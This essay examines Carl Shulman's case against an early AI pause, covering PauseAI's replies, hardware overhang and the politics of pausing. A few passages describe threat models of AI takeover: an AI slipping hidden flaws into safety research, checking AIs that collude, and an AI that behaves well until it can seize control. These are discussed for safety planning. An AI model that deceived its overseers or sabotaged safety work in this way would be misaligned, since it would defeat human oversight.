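# Carl Shulman's case against an early AI pause and for keeping the ability to pause later

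## What Shulman argued, and which kind of pause he opposed

A pause in AI development is a halt to training AI models more capable than today's, either for a set time or until some condition is met. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month halt. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, did not sign it, although he thinks AI could overthrow human governments. He objected to the timing and doubted that the right people would comply. People who share his worries but oppose pausing now still cite him.

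In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023), Dwarkesh Patel introduced Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk, and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Patel said that Shulman kept a very low profile and that many earlier podcast guests had credited him with their biggest ideas. Shulman expects an intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates rapidly once AI does the work of improving AI, and he thinks the outcome will more likely than not be good. He has also said that he would personally be better off if AI came twenty years later, but that society shouldn't decide the timing on that basis.

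PauseAI is a grassroots campaign for a halt. Holly Elmore, who calls herself one of its founders, runs PauseAI US and has led protests at OpenAI. The main demand at these protests is always "Pause AI", whatever the news of the day. According to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *Pause Advocacy*, PauseAI wants an international treaty and a safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

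### The two statements of 2023

The March letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. They wanted a halt that outsiders could verify and that covered "all key actors", and they said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, but the labs ignored the request.

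Few people defended a six-month pause, even among those who wanted some kind of pause. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* that the organisers of a debate on pausing could not find any participant to argue for six months, although many of the participants had signed the letter. Alexander calls the letter a compromise that people signed to show support for one or another of the positions it lay between. One common complaint was that the companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause would not stop anything.

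In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories said the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask anyone to stop anything, and the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes the text as a letter acknowledging the risk. Several chief executives of leading AI companies signed it, though they had not signed the March letter.

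Shulman took the same position in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. Wiblin asked about a written comment in which Shulman had criticised mandatory pauses, and Shulman replied that he would support the second statement but not the first. He said that anyone proposing a pause has to explain what would happen during it. His "key reason" for not supporting the first statement was that extra time does the most good when AI is powerful and changing fast, and in 2023 AI was less powerful and changing more slowly than he had in mind. He added that a pause observed by only some developers changes which developers lead.

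### Where he made each claim

Shulman has made his case in pieces, mostly in interviews. The second part of Patel's 2023 interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, contains Shulman's account of how racing erodes caution. His refusal to back the letter comes from the 2024 interview. In May 2025 he returned to the subject in written comments on Nate Sharpe's (2025) post *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people who work on AI risk.

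| Claim | Where Shulman made it |
|---|---|
| AI progress accelerates sharply once AI does much of AI research | Patel, part 1, 2023 |
| Companies within months of each other will take risks, so governments must limit the race | Patel, part 2, 2023 |
| A country a year or two ahead can afford to hold back | Patel, part 2, 2023 |
| He supports the extinction statement and not the pause letter | 80,000 Hours, 2024 |
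| If only the worried stop, the least worried gain | 80,000 Hours, 2024 |
| An early pause costs too much political capital for what it achieves | 80,000 Hours, 2024 |
| Campaigners should ask for an agreement between states | Comments under Sharpe, 2025 |

In 2024, Shulman noted that the letter restricted the training of large models but left countries free to build up semiconductor industries and server farms. He took this as a reason why those who stayed out of a pause would gain on those who joined. His point differs from hardware overhang, which critics of the letter often bring up. That is the worry that chips pile up during a halt and allow a sudden jump afterwards.

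### Voluntary, unilateral and binding pauses

Much of the disagreement between Shulman and the campaigners comes from using the word "pause" for several policies. In a voluntary pause, companies choose to stop. In a unilateral pause, one or a few companies or countries stop while their rivals continue. A pause is often both, but it can be unilateral without being voluntary. For example, if the US government ordered every American lab to stop, the labs would have no choice, but Chinese labs could continue. In a binding international pause, the major powers agree to stop and enforce the agreement on one another.

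Campaigners have since drafted binding pauses. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Shulman once did research, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while people keep access to current AI applications. In July 2026 Semafor reported on a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, for the two countries to cooperate on a temporary halt to frontier research.

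The 2023 letter is harder to classify because on paper it covered everyone, with government action as the fallback. Shulman judged it by the effect it would have had. In the thread under Sharpe's post, he called it "nominally global" and argued that at the time it in fact applied only to the leading American lab. He wrote that even full compliance would not have affected China's efforts to catch up in semiconductors or stopped Chinese labs from catching up in algorithms. That fairly describes a six-month voluntary halt at the GPT-4 level. It is less fair to the fallback clause, though the signatories offered no plan for getting the Chinese and American governments to step in together.

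### If only the worried stop

On compliance, Shulman argued that if only the companies whose chief executives signed the extinction statement paused, the companies least concerned about catastrophe would keep working and gain relative influence. He applied the same reasoning to countries. When he spoke in 2024, the United States and its allies led in chip design and production, and Washington was restricting exports to some rivals. A unilateral pause would give part of that advantage to countries that kept going.

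Shulman argues that it matters who leads, even if the technology endangers everyone, because a leader may have slack, meaning spare time it can spend on safety without losing first place. He had described the problem to Patel in 2023. When several companies are within months of one another, each can take a risk now and perhaps win an enormous prize, or hold back and watch a competitor take much the same risk. A company that holds back gives up a lot and hardly makes the world safer. Between countries, he said, a leader that is a year or two ahead can decline to build, say, a robot army that might turn on its makers. Once the gap closes, fear of the rival may push it into taking that chance.

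Sharpe had summarised Shulman's position in four points: a pause does more good later, a failed pause discredits the next one, a partial pause achieves little, and cheaper policies should come first. Shulman replied that the summary left out his most important argument, the one about slack. He wrote that if the United States slows down without an agreement strong enough to hold, its lead over China shrinks, which leaves less room to stop "when it counts". This is a stronger objection than Sharpe's third point, because on Shulman's view a partial pause uses up time that the leader will need later.

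A toy calculation, not Shulman's own, makes the claim easier to test. If the leading country is L months ahead and pauses for P months while its rival advances at a fraction r of its usual speed, the lead after the pause is L − rP months. With a twelve-month lead and a six-month pause, the leader is still six months ahead if the rival does not slow down (r = 1), and nine months ahead if the rival slows to half speed (r = 0.5).

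Larks, a forum user replying under Sharpe's post, gave three ways the argument could fail, each corresponding to a different value in that formula. The pause might last so long that the rival takes a commanding lead, with more slack than anyone had before. The rival might feel less rushed and also stop, which puts r near zero. Or the rival might slow down considerably because it had relied on copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Shulman thought the first two were possible but less likely. He thought the third was partly right, but that the gap would still shrink on balance, and that most of the slowing would come early, when it does the least good. Neither of them estimated how much a follower relies on the leader, though the size of the effect depends on this.

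Larks also suggested imagining how welcome a credible Chinese pause would be, and then asking how many of its benefits an American pause would share. It would share some, such as giving the other side less incentive to rush. But the two differ in a way that matters for Shulman's argument, because an American pause would narrow the US lead over China rather than widen it.

Matthew Barnett, another commenter there, disputed a different step in the argument. Drawing on a model by the economist Chad Jones, he argued that AI companies are not in a classic race. Their founders and staff would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, and the main benefits of AI would spread well beyond the winning firm, so each company already weighs most of the costs and benefits. On his view, the companies move at different speeds because they disagree about the facts. In his 2023 account, Shulman assumed instead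 that the firm that wins the race gains profit and position it would otherwise lose. Investors have put billions into individual labs, which suggests that they expect the winner to keep a good share of the benefits. Even if Barnett is right, the first half of Shulman's argument still holds and may be stronger, because if the companies differ in their beliefs about risk, a voluntary pause removes the most cautious ones.

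Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, shared Shulman's worry. He wrote in *We're not ready* that the world was far from prepared even for early versions of models that pose catastrophic risks, but he feared that campaigning for an immediate pause might produce a partial one, with regulation stopping work in some countries and not others.

### The outcomes he would prefer

In the 2024 interview, Shulman ranked three ways the most dangerous period, when AI comes close to fully automating AI research, might go. He thought the best might be an international deal that regulates the pace of progress during that period. The second best was a race between large international blocs in which the leader is well ahead, can spend six months or even twelve or more on safety instead of two, and can also guard against a coup. The worst was a very close race between companies, which he called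 a "corporate free-for-all".

The ranking explains how he can oppose one pause and welcome another. A halt that only cautious American labs observe moves the world from the second outcome towards the third, while an enforced agreement moves it towards the first. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he "might have a different view" of a binding agreement backed by all the great powers, which seemed to him "much more suitable". He had made part of this case in 2023, when he told Patel that the United States, the European Union, Russia and China share an obvious interest in AI not overthrowing every human government. He also thinks governments should stop their own companies from racing recklessly, and he praised the American executive order of 2023, which required developers to report on the training of powerful models.

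By 2025 Shulman was comparing the choice with nuclear disarmament. In a comment under Sharpe's post, he wrote that he is a "big fan" of agreements to cut arsenals but would oppose NATO destroying all its weapons at once and then facing extortion from Russia and China. The comparison fits a long American halt better than a six-month one, which is closer to a modest unilateral cut. He accepted that modest cuts can be a good gesture when they leave a deterrent in place, but he thought that evening up the AI race would mean giving up far more. He also believes that advanced AI might turn on the country that owns it, which warheads do not do, but he did not address this difference in the comment.

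### PauseAI's reply, and what Shulman told Elmore

Elmore first responded in that thread that Shulman "should know better". After he explained that he objected to a unilateral halt, she wrote that this made much more sense, because the pause PauseAI asks for is international. Shulman confirmed that his earlier comments had been about the 2023 letter. Her reply describes PauseAI's main demand correctly, and it means that the compliance argument does not apply to the campaign's treaty proposal.

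PauseAI's website, however, also urged individual countries to act right away. When a participant in the thread raised this, Elmore answered that every country has a moral duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, whatever the others do. Speaking for herself, she added that a unilateral pause would be safer than none, because if the United States stopped, its competitors would have no frontier research to imitate and would need longer to reach the same insights. This is Larks's third scenario, so Shulman's answer to that scenario applies here, and he and Elmore still disagree about unilateral pauses.

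The matter came up again a month later in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a running thread that Elmore opened on the same forum in 2022. A user named Denkenberger had cited Shulman as someone who thinks a pause would raise the overall risk. On 15 June 2025 Elmore replied that this was not what Shulman had said. She reported that he had recently messaged her to clarify that he meant unilateral pauses would be bad, and that he had said it "way at the beginning of Pause talk". Her second-hand account of this private message agrees with what Shulman had written publicly in May, though the remarks at issue date from 2024, more than a year after the letter.

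Denkenberger answered with long quotations from the 2024 interview. In them Shulman says that a pause will do much more good later, that a voluntary one might use up the chance of a later one, and that an early pause would come "quite far down the list" of what he would ask of policymakers. Denkenberger concluded that Shulman might support a universal pause but would rather have it later than now. The quotations support him on timing, since the case for waiting does not depend on who takes part. But they don't show Shulman rejecting an early pause under a binding agreement among the great powers. In 2024 he said only that he might see such an agreement differently. A year later he advised campaigners to make an agreement between states their "full ask", and to consider what lasting effects their campaign would have if no such agreement came.

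## Why delay may be worth more later, and what chips do to an early pause

Shulman's case for waiting depends on how fast he expects the intelligence explosion to be. Hardware overhang is another argument against an early pause, because it could cancel most of the delay the pause would otherwise cause.

### How AI could speed up its own development

Shulman explained the intelligence explosion to Patel using data from the chip industry. As the computing power a dollar buys rose a million-fold, the labour and investment behind the improvements rose 18-fold, so about twenty doublings of output took a little over four doublings of input. While humans do the research, the need for more and more researchers slows progress. But if computers could do it, each doubling of computing power would also double the research workforce, a much larger increase than the next doubling requires.

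Shulman expects software to improve first. A company can use a better training method immediately on every chip in its data centres, but it has to wait for a factory to make a better chip, and the new design doesn't speed up the chips it already owns. He estimated that each doubling of software efficiency would roughly double the AI labour available, while making the next doubling take 25 to 35 percent more effort.

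The process can start well before AI matches people at everything. Shulman looks for the point where AI raises researchers' productivity by 50 to 100 percent. In his example, better software doubles effective compute (computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it) every eight months. AI's help cuts that to four months, and as the AI improves and helps more, the time falls to two months and towards one. The acceleration ends when better software can get no more out of the existing hardware, and by then he expects AI to be far beyond human ability.

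These figures imply that software progress would speed up very quickly. Suppose AI does all the research, each software doubling doubles the AI workforce, and each doubling takes 30 percent more effort than the last. Each doubling would then take 65 percent (1.3/2) as long as the one before. The first would take 8 months, the next 5.2, then 3.4, then 2.2, and so on. However many doublings there were, they would take less than 23 months in total.

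A 2025 estimate in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* implies slower acceleration than Shulman's percentages do. It depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if that number is above one. Shulman's percentages imply a number between 2.3 and 3.1. Forethought's median is 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and its researchers think there is about a 60 percent chance that software progress keeps accelerating after an initial jump. At 1.2, if one doubling of software efficiency takes eight months, the next takes 7.1 months and the one after that takes 6.3.

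### Months against years

Shulman told Patel that, competition aside, there is no reason to go through the explosion in a few months rather than a couple of years. If going slower would avert a 10 percent risk of disaster, he said, it is "a clear win" to take one, two or three years. He put the chance that AI will overthrow the world's governments, by force or trickery, at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. On those odds, a slowdown would have to cut the risk by 40 to 50 percent to lower it by ten percentage points. Even a much smaller cut would justify a delay of a year or two, given what he thinks is at stake.

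Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a later delay could mean having six months or two years for a safety task instead of two months. To illustrate with made-up durations, suppose the dangerous transition takes two months and the run-up to it takes three years. Adding six months to the transition extends it from two months to eight, which is four times as long. Adding six months to the run-up extends it from 36 months to 42, a gain of 17 percent, and the transition still lasts only two months, though it starts half a year later.

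The comparison somewhat overstates the value of the late pause because it measures the added time as a proportion of the transition. Training a new researcher or negotiating a treaty takes about as many months in either period, so late time is worth more only if people can achieve more in each month. The proportion also depends on the speed of the explosion. If the transition takes two years, as it might under slower estimates, a six-month pause lengthens it by only a quarter.

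Shulman also values early time. In the 2000s he might have put the risk of takeover at 10 percent, partly because he hoped for 40 or 50 years to build a movement and prepare. He told Patel in 2023 that those decades had not materialised. But he was talking about the loss of decades, and a six-month pause would restore very little of that time.

### Whether safety research needs stronger models

A month of delay may achieve more later partly because AI itself could then do safety research. When Patel asked where the 75 percent chance of avoiding a takeover came from, Shulman gave roughly comparable credit to precautions taken beforehand and to a "genuinely terrifying" final stretch, lasting a few months or hopefully longer, in which AI does the research and people check it. He said that safety received less than 1 percent of the effort going into AI at the time. Governments could require companies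 to spend 50 or even 90 percent of their AI budgets on it, and automated researchers could use the money quickly.

However, the AI helpers may be untrustworthy by then. An AI that wants to take over has a reason to submit safety research with a hidden flaw, and any AIs checking the work may also want to take over. Shulman accepts this danger, but he thinks people can verify much more than they can invent. He proposed giving an AI control of the keyboard of an isolated computer and rewarding it for breaking through the defences and making a blue banana appear on the screen. If the banana appeared, people would know the defences had failed, even if nobody understood how. Such tests work for break-ins with a visible result, but researchers learn less from them about an AI that behaves well until it has a real chance to take over.

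Shulman also suggested using many weaker models, each on a small piece of the problem, instead of a few brilliant ones. That would be slower, and he described it as a way to use whatever time the developers have gained. So a late pause would give researchers strong models to work with and also let them choose weaker, safer ones.

Nora Belrose, who argued against any pause in a 2023 debate, thought safety researchers needed advanced models to experiment on. According to Astral Codex Ten, Belrose said that armchair theorising before such models existed had led the field into dead ends that still confuse it. Daniel Filan, another participant, replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom got some things right in that period, including the rough direction of later research.

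Elmore questioned the premise in early 2024, in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. She objected that building a model before testing it means building something nobody knows to be safe. Before 2017, she said, few people did safety research that avoided advancing AI's abilities, and such research might do far better with the funding of a Manhattan Project. Nobody has tried that, so her hope is hard to assess. But Belrose's objection is weaker now than in 2023, when a halt would have left researchers with GPT-4. They would now have far stronger models to study during a halt.

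### The dispute over when to stop

In his Astral Codex Ten summary of the 2023 debate, Scott Alexander described a "surgical pause", which comes closest to Shulman's view. Developers would stop just before AI became dangerous and pause for slightly less time than their lead over competitors. If the West were two years ahead of China, Alexander wrote, it would pause for 1.9999 years. A leading company could do this alone, although it could pause for longer with help from others.

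Alexander saw that the plan's weakness is that people may not know when AI is about to become dangerous or how large the lead is. The plan's supporters advised being very cautious about both. Elmore rejects the idea altogether. She told The Inside View that anyone who knew where the cliff was would already have solved much of the problem, and that governments need to hear the request long before they act on it. She wants a pause to start now and last until AI is safe.

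Shulman's forecast strengthens her objection. If the transition takes two months, a government that reacts two months late misses all of it, while one that acts a year early still gets a pause, though a less useful one. Anyone who wants to wait therefore has to show that people would notice the start of the acceleration and could stop it within weeks.

### What piles up during a pause

Alexander's summary also includes the standard account of hardware overhang. A pause on training might slow progress on algorithms a little, because researchers would have fewer large models to test them on, but it would not slow chip development at all. He thought gradual progress was safer than the jump that would follow the pause, because it lets people find faults while the systems are still fairly simple.

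Shulman gave Patel the growth rates needed to estimate the size of that jump, citing Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Spending on training was doubling about every six months and chip efficiency about every two years, while better algorithms doubled what the same chips could do in less than a year. If we assume twelve months for algorithms, a six-month pause covers one doubling from spending, a quarter of a doubling from chips and half a doubling from algorithms. That makes 1.75 doublings, or 2^1.75 ≈ 3.4 times the effective compute. If all three trends continue during the pause, almost no delay remains at the end, because companies then train the model they would have been able to train by that time anyway.

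If algorithms stop improving during a six-month pause because nobody can test them at scale, progress is half a doubling short when the pause ends. Developers need about 1.7 months to make that up at the normal rate of seven doublings every 24 months, so the pause delays AI by about 1.7 months.

The trends are faster now. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute is growing fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. Part of that growth comes from chip performance per dollar, which improves 49 percent a year, and most of the rest comes from spending. Software progress is harder to measure, but the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Together, these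 rates multiply effective compute by about 50 a year, compared with about 11 at Shulman's rates.

The table shows both sets of rates for a six-month pause. "Software" covers algorithms and training data, and "purchases" covers growth in chip spending. In each case, as soon as the pause ends, companies can use everything that has accumulated.

| What continues during the pause | Effective compute at the end, 2023 rates | Delay left, 2023 rates | Effective compute at the end, current rates | Delay left, current rates |
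|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, purchases and chip design | 3.4× | none | 7.1× | none |
| Purchases and chip design | 2.4× | 1.7 months | 2.2× | 3.5 months |
| Software and chip design | 1.7× | 3.4 months | 3.9× | 1.9 months |
| Chip design only | 1.2× | 5.1 months | 1.2× | 5.4 months |

At current rates, the jump is larger if everything continues. Software also makes up a larger share of progress, so a pause that stops software work preserves about twice as much delay as it would on the 2023 figures. But the 3.5 months could be anywhere from 1.8 to 4.3, given the range for software in Epoch AI's estimate.

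Other estimates fall inside that range. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), compared the prices of running open models and, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, found that software efficiency improves about threefold a year. That would leave 2.4 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast developers reduce the computing power needed to match an existing ability. Its author expects about a twentyfold reduction in the next year, which would leave 3.9 months.

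The stock of chips grows more slowly than the largest training runs. Total computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* in November 2026. At that rate, there would be about 1.6 times as much after six months. Training runs have grown faster than the stock by using a larger share of it or running for longer. Companies could do more of that after a pause, but only up to a point.

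After a six-month pause, the jump would be no bigger than half a year of ordinary progress. The danger grows with the length of the pause. At the current rate, ten years of better chip design alone would give developers about 54 times as much computing power for the same money. Matthew Barnett warned in the debate that a temporary moratorium might become indefinite, as the one on above-ground nuclear tests did. He thought such a pause would either collapse, releasing all the accumulated capability at once, or need ever harsher international pressure to hold. Belrose expected trouble sooner, as countries outside the pause caught up and governments inside it came under pressure to lift it quickly, making a gradual exit difficult.

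### Restricting chips, and ending a pause gradually

Elmore thinks people exaggerate the overhang. She argued in The Inside View that companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train larger models. AI data centres are by far the main use of these chips, she said, and there are "only so many Pixar movies" to render. Chip factories also depend on a fragile supply chain that would shrink without customers. She considers better algorithms a more serious technical problem for a pause. As algorithms improve, the same hardware can do more, so regulators have to police smaller and smaller collections of chips. She therefore wants any pause law to cover algorithms as well.

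Her point about customers was stronger in early 2024 than it is now, at least for a pause that covers only training. Companies also buy chips to run existing models. According to Epoch AI, the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, faster than computing capacity as a whole. If people keep using today's AI during a pause, much of that demand will remain, and companies could switch these chips to training on the day the pause ends.

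A pause that also limits chip purchases avoids most of this. In the table, stopping both purchases and software work preserves more than five of the six months at either set of rates. Shulman complained that the 2023 letter left countries free to build chip factories and server farms, and the overhang is a second reason for a pause to cover them. A commenter who debated Belrose under *AI pause will likely backfire* wanted governments to start by monitoring computing power and enforcing existing law on AI, and stressed that none of these first steps was a pause. They would still help with one, since a government cannot limit chips it has not located.

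The other reply is that a pause could end when a condition is met. A fixed end date would let every company prepare a large training run for the day after. In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky said he would probably welcome an American moratorium on training runs larger than any so far, lasting until scientists had a convincing way to put limits on the risk. Despite his worry about partial pauses, he would favour this even before any progress on international enforcement.

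Ending a pause on evidence does not by itself remove the overhang, because more chips accumulate the longer the pause lasts. Regulators would also have to raise the limit on training in steps. If they let it grow fivefold a year from where it stood, training would resume at its old pace and the accumulated hardware would not cause a jump. But given Belrose's point about rivals, a government that fears falling behind may not have the patience to raise the limit in steps.

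### How far progress depends on computing power

All these estimates treat software as a separate source of progress. Later research has supported Shulman's 2023 warning to Patel that software progress depends partly on chips, since companies with more chips can run more experiments and some methods help only in very large models.

Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), trained small models with older and newer methods and compared how much computing power each needed. The advantage of a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM design grew with scale, from 6.3-fold at 10^15 calculations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. The team attributed 88 percent of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to methods whose advantage grows with scale. The switch to Transformers and a better balance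 between model size and training data accounted for most of the total gains. But the team ran no experiment above about 10^18 calculations and extrapolated to 10^23.

If the finding holds at that scale, it makes the overhang worse. After a pause, companies would recover the gains from using known methods on more chips as soon as they used the chips they had accumulated. They would lose only the gains from new research. As a rough estimate, applying the 88 percent share to current rates suggests that a pause on software work but not chip purchases would preserve about 0.4 months of delay instead of 3.5. A limit on chips would then be the most important part of an early pause.

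Some evidence points the other way. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that the most important advances tend to depend on scale but that some do not. According to Epoch AI, models also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Companies could keep improving their data during a pause on large training runs, which would also shorten the delay.

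Dependence on computing power could also make the transition slower than Shulman's example suggests. If software gains need ever larger training runs, a million AI researchers could not speed up progress for long without more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that better algorithms could ease this limit by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, so that AI researchers could run more experiments on the same hardware. The Epoch AI article rates a software-driven explosion as less likely than its author previously thought, but still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in one year, once AI has automated the research, at about 15 percent.

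## Whether asking for a pause early uses up support or builds it

Even if a month of delay is worth more later, campaigners might do best to ask for it now, since governments could take years to agree. Shulman's objection is partly political. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he agreed with Wiblin's argument that, whatever the level of public concern, people worried about AI should ask for measures that add a lot of safety and annoy their opponents little. Wiblin called this the "efficient bundle". Opinions range from serious worry about AI to thinking the worry is ridiculous, and a six-month moratorium is a poor choice because it infuriates people who want the benefits of AI soon and adds little safety, or possibly reduces it.

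### What different requests cost

Shulman distinguished between how he would vote in a referendum that used up no political capital and what he would spend political capital on. Political capital here means the limited willingness of policymakers and allies to back demanding measures. He would put two things ahead of an early pause: intense work on making AI systems do what their developers intend, and giving governments the power to stop companies from cutting corners disastrously in a race. He said governments want that power anyway because they want to steer where AI is going. He also favoured measures against AI-assisted coups, misinformation and bioterrorism, which people with quite different worries can support.

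A measure that is easy to pass may also be easy to undo. Shulman praised the 2023 executive order on reporting because it required little sacrifice and kept a later pause possible, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

People who cite Shulman often merge three claims:

- **A pause now is bad on its merits.** Shulman said in 2024 that a six-month pause "around now" probably was.
- **Asking for a pause costs more than asking for other things.** He was firm about this, and it would hold even if the pause did some good.
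- **Getting a pause now forfeits a later one.** He said only that this was possible, "especially" if the pause was voluntary. Denkenberger's version, that society "may only get one shot at a pause", goes further.

An early pause could prevent a later one in two ways. It could use up the leading country's margin over its rivals, though a binding international pause would mostly avoid this. Politicians and the public may also be unwilling to pause twice, though campaigners dispute this second claim.

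Stephen Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, also looked for a request that would meet less opposition, and drew on housing politics. People who fight new building near their homes ask for homes that are affordable, attractive to the neighbours and harmless to wildlife, and seldom say they oppose housing. Few people can argue with those requests. Clare's equivalent for AI was that a company should not release an unprecedentedly large model with surprising abilities unless it can prove the model is safe.

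One commenter replied that nobody knows how to prove this, so the demand amounts to a pause. If so, opponents would probably realize that too, and asking for it would use up more support. Clare's rule also restricts release, while a pause restricts training, so under Clare's rule a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally.

### Elmore's case for asking now

Elmore thinks that trying to time a pause is "too galaxy-brained" (too clever to work). When a forum user asked for her response to Shulman, she said that PauseAI would gain political capital through time and conversation, not use it up. She argued that people need time to get used to an idea, and that a frightening AI accident will help the case for a pause mainly if people already see a pause as the way to prevent such accidents. In her 2025 argument with Denkenberger, she called the one-shot claim "asinine".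 She wrote that only the AI industry and effective altruists dislike the idea of a pause, and that they threaten to withdraw support they never gave.

Denkenberger wanted people to draft legislation and build up the field now, but to campaign for a pause that starts when AI crosses some agreed threshold. He worried that asking for an immediate pause could put off people who would have supported a later one. Elmore answered that no one can reliably time a request. She has also argued that campaigners who call a moratorium unrealistic help make it so.

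PauseAI similarly argued in a 2026 appeal for funds that a movement has to build the capacity to use a political opening before one comes. It had recently run a campaign across 12 national groups and a protest of 300 people in London, which it called the largest AI safety protest to date. That is a small base, and PauseAI had money only until October 2026.

Another forum user thought that campaigning now might not bring a pause too early. They argued that a pause in the near future is very unlikely unless AI becomes a much bigger political issue, and that if it does, the dangerous period has probably arrived. Campaigning now would then mostly help prepare for a late pause. This is a good reply to the fear of winning too early if public alarm rises with the danger. But people may turn against AI over jobs or data centres well before AI can automate AI research, and a pause won on those grounds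 could still come early.

Shulman expects clear evidence of AI's power to create much more political momentum. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, gives reasons why a pause would also become harder. AI that can do most jobs as well as skilled people will be so valuable that companies will lobby harder to continue. It will also help small groups do AI research in secret, making a pause harder to enforce. And society may change so much that plans made today no longer work. Dickens concedes that job losses might anger the public enough to outweigh the financial incentive to continue. Nobody knows yet which effect would be larger, but Shulman's expectation of more political will later doesn't account for the greater obstacles a pause would face by then.

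### Whether there can be only one pause

In a forum discussion that opened in April 2026, a user asked why people assume there can be only one pause. The user suggested that a first pause could build institutions and set a precedent, and that researchers could use it to make the next AI systems safer. The user accepted that if the world has the will for only one short pause, the best time for it is unclear.

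In the same exchange, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, said he had usually thought people have "limited chips" to spend on pausing. He guessed that a pause would do significantly more good, plausibly ten times as much, once AI could help with the problems under discussion. He would prefer an international pause in two years to one now. He granted that a pause today might make another more likely, but thought people might see nothing useful come of it and refuse a second. He thought a pause just after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful.

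Davidson nonetheless supports efforts to bring a pause closer. He wrote that the world is very far from a pause and may well need one in two years. He agreed with Elmore that quibbling over the date could do damage if it makes any pause less likely. He called all of this very tentative. Someone can therefore accept Shulman's view of timing, as Davidson does, and still want people to campaign now.

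Katja Grace, of the forecasting group AI Impacts, made the case for precedent more strongly in mid-2026. She thinks the belief that a pause is impossible keeps many people from supporting one, and that a first pause would prove them wrong and leave the machinery in place for another. She argued that governments should not be trying the most important action in the world for the first time when it matters most.

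A commenter responded with the example of the Covid pandemic, which gave governments practice with emergency measures but also created opponents of those measures, who have since had years to organise. The commenter thought a first attempt helps only if people come to believe it worked and was fair. Another replied that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, whereas most people would hardly notice a pause in AI research. This difference is real, since people could keep using existing models, but it also means the public would see little direct benefit from a pause, so Davidson's worry about a pause with nothing to show for it still applies.

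### What Hubinger wrote about winning

A forum user replying to the same question as Elmore quoted a passage from *AI coordination needs clear wins*, a 2022 post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, and called its point a major crux with Shulman. Hubinger writes that getting laws through Congress brings American presidents more legislative success, higher approval and long-term gains for their party, rather than using up their influence. He concludes that people who save their influence for the moment it matters most have misunderstood how influence works.

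The post was about cooperation between AI companies, and the quotation omits an important qualification. In the next paragraph, Hubinger warns that trying to use influence and failing has the opposite effect. He recommends starting with small, clear wins and working up to larger ones.

With that paragraph restored, the argument partly supports each side. It counts against the idea that an early pause would use up the chance of a later one, since governments that had carried out one pause successfully would find the next easier. But it gives little support to a campaign that makes its largest demand first and is likely to lose. The modest measures on Shulman's list look more like Hubinger's small wins. The evidence about presidents also may not apply well to a protest group, which holds no office and has no party in Congress.

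### A worked example

Whether a campaign for an early pause is worthwhile can depend on a small change in the chance of a late one. As an illustration, suppose an early pause has a value of 1 and a late pause a value of 10, which matches Davidson's guess, and a campaign gives a 5 percent chance of an early pause. The expected gain is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Each percentage point taken off the chance of a late pause reduces the expected value by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The campaign therefore does more harm than good if it lowers that chance by more than half a percentage point.

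This leaves out Shulman's view that an early pause may do harm. The last column of the table counts the early pause as −1 instead.

| Campaign's effect on the chance of a late pause | Net value if an early pause is worth 1 | Net value if an early pause is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1 point | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Falls by 0.5 points | 0 | −0.10 |
| No change | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Rises by 0.5 points | +0.10 | 0 |
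| Rises by 1 point | +0.15 | +0.05 |

If Elmore is right that campaigning builds support, raising the chance of a late pause by even one percentage point is worth twice as much as the direct chance of an early pause. That increase would justify the campaign even if an early pause did some harm.

In the same terms, suppose the one-pause-only claim is true, so that winning an early pause rules out a late one that would otherwise happen with probability q. Winning the early pause then gains 1 and loses an expected 10q, so it is worthwhile only if q is below 10 percent. Someone who shares Dickens's doubts about a late pause might well put q that low and accept the trade. At q = 30 percent, the expected loss is three times the gain.

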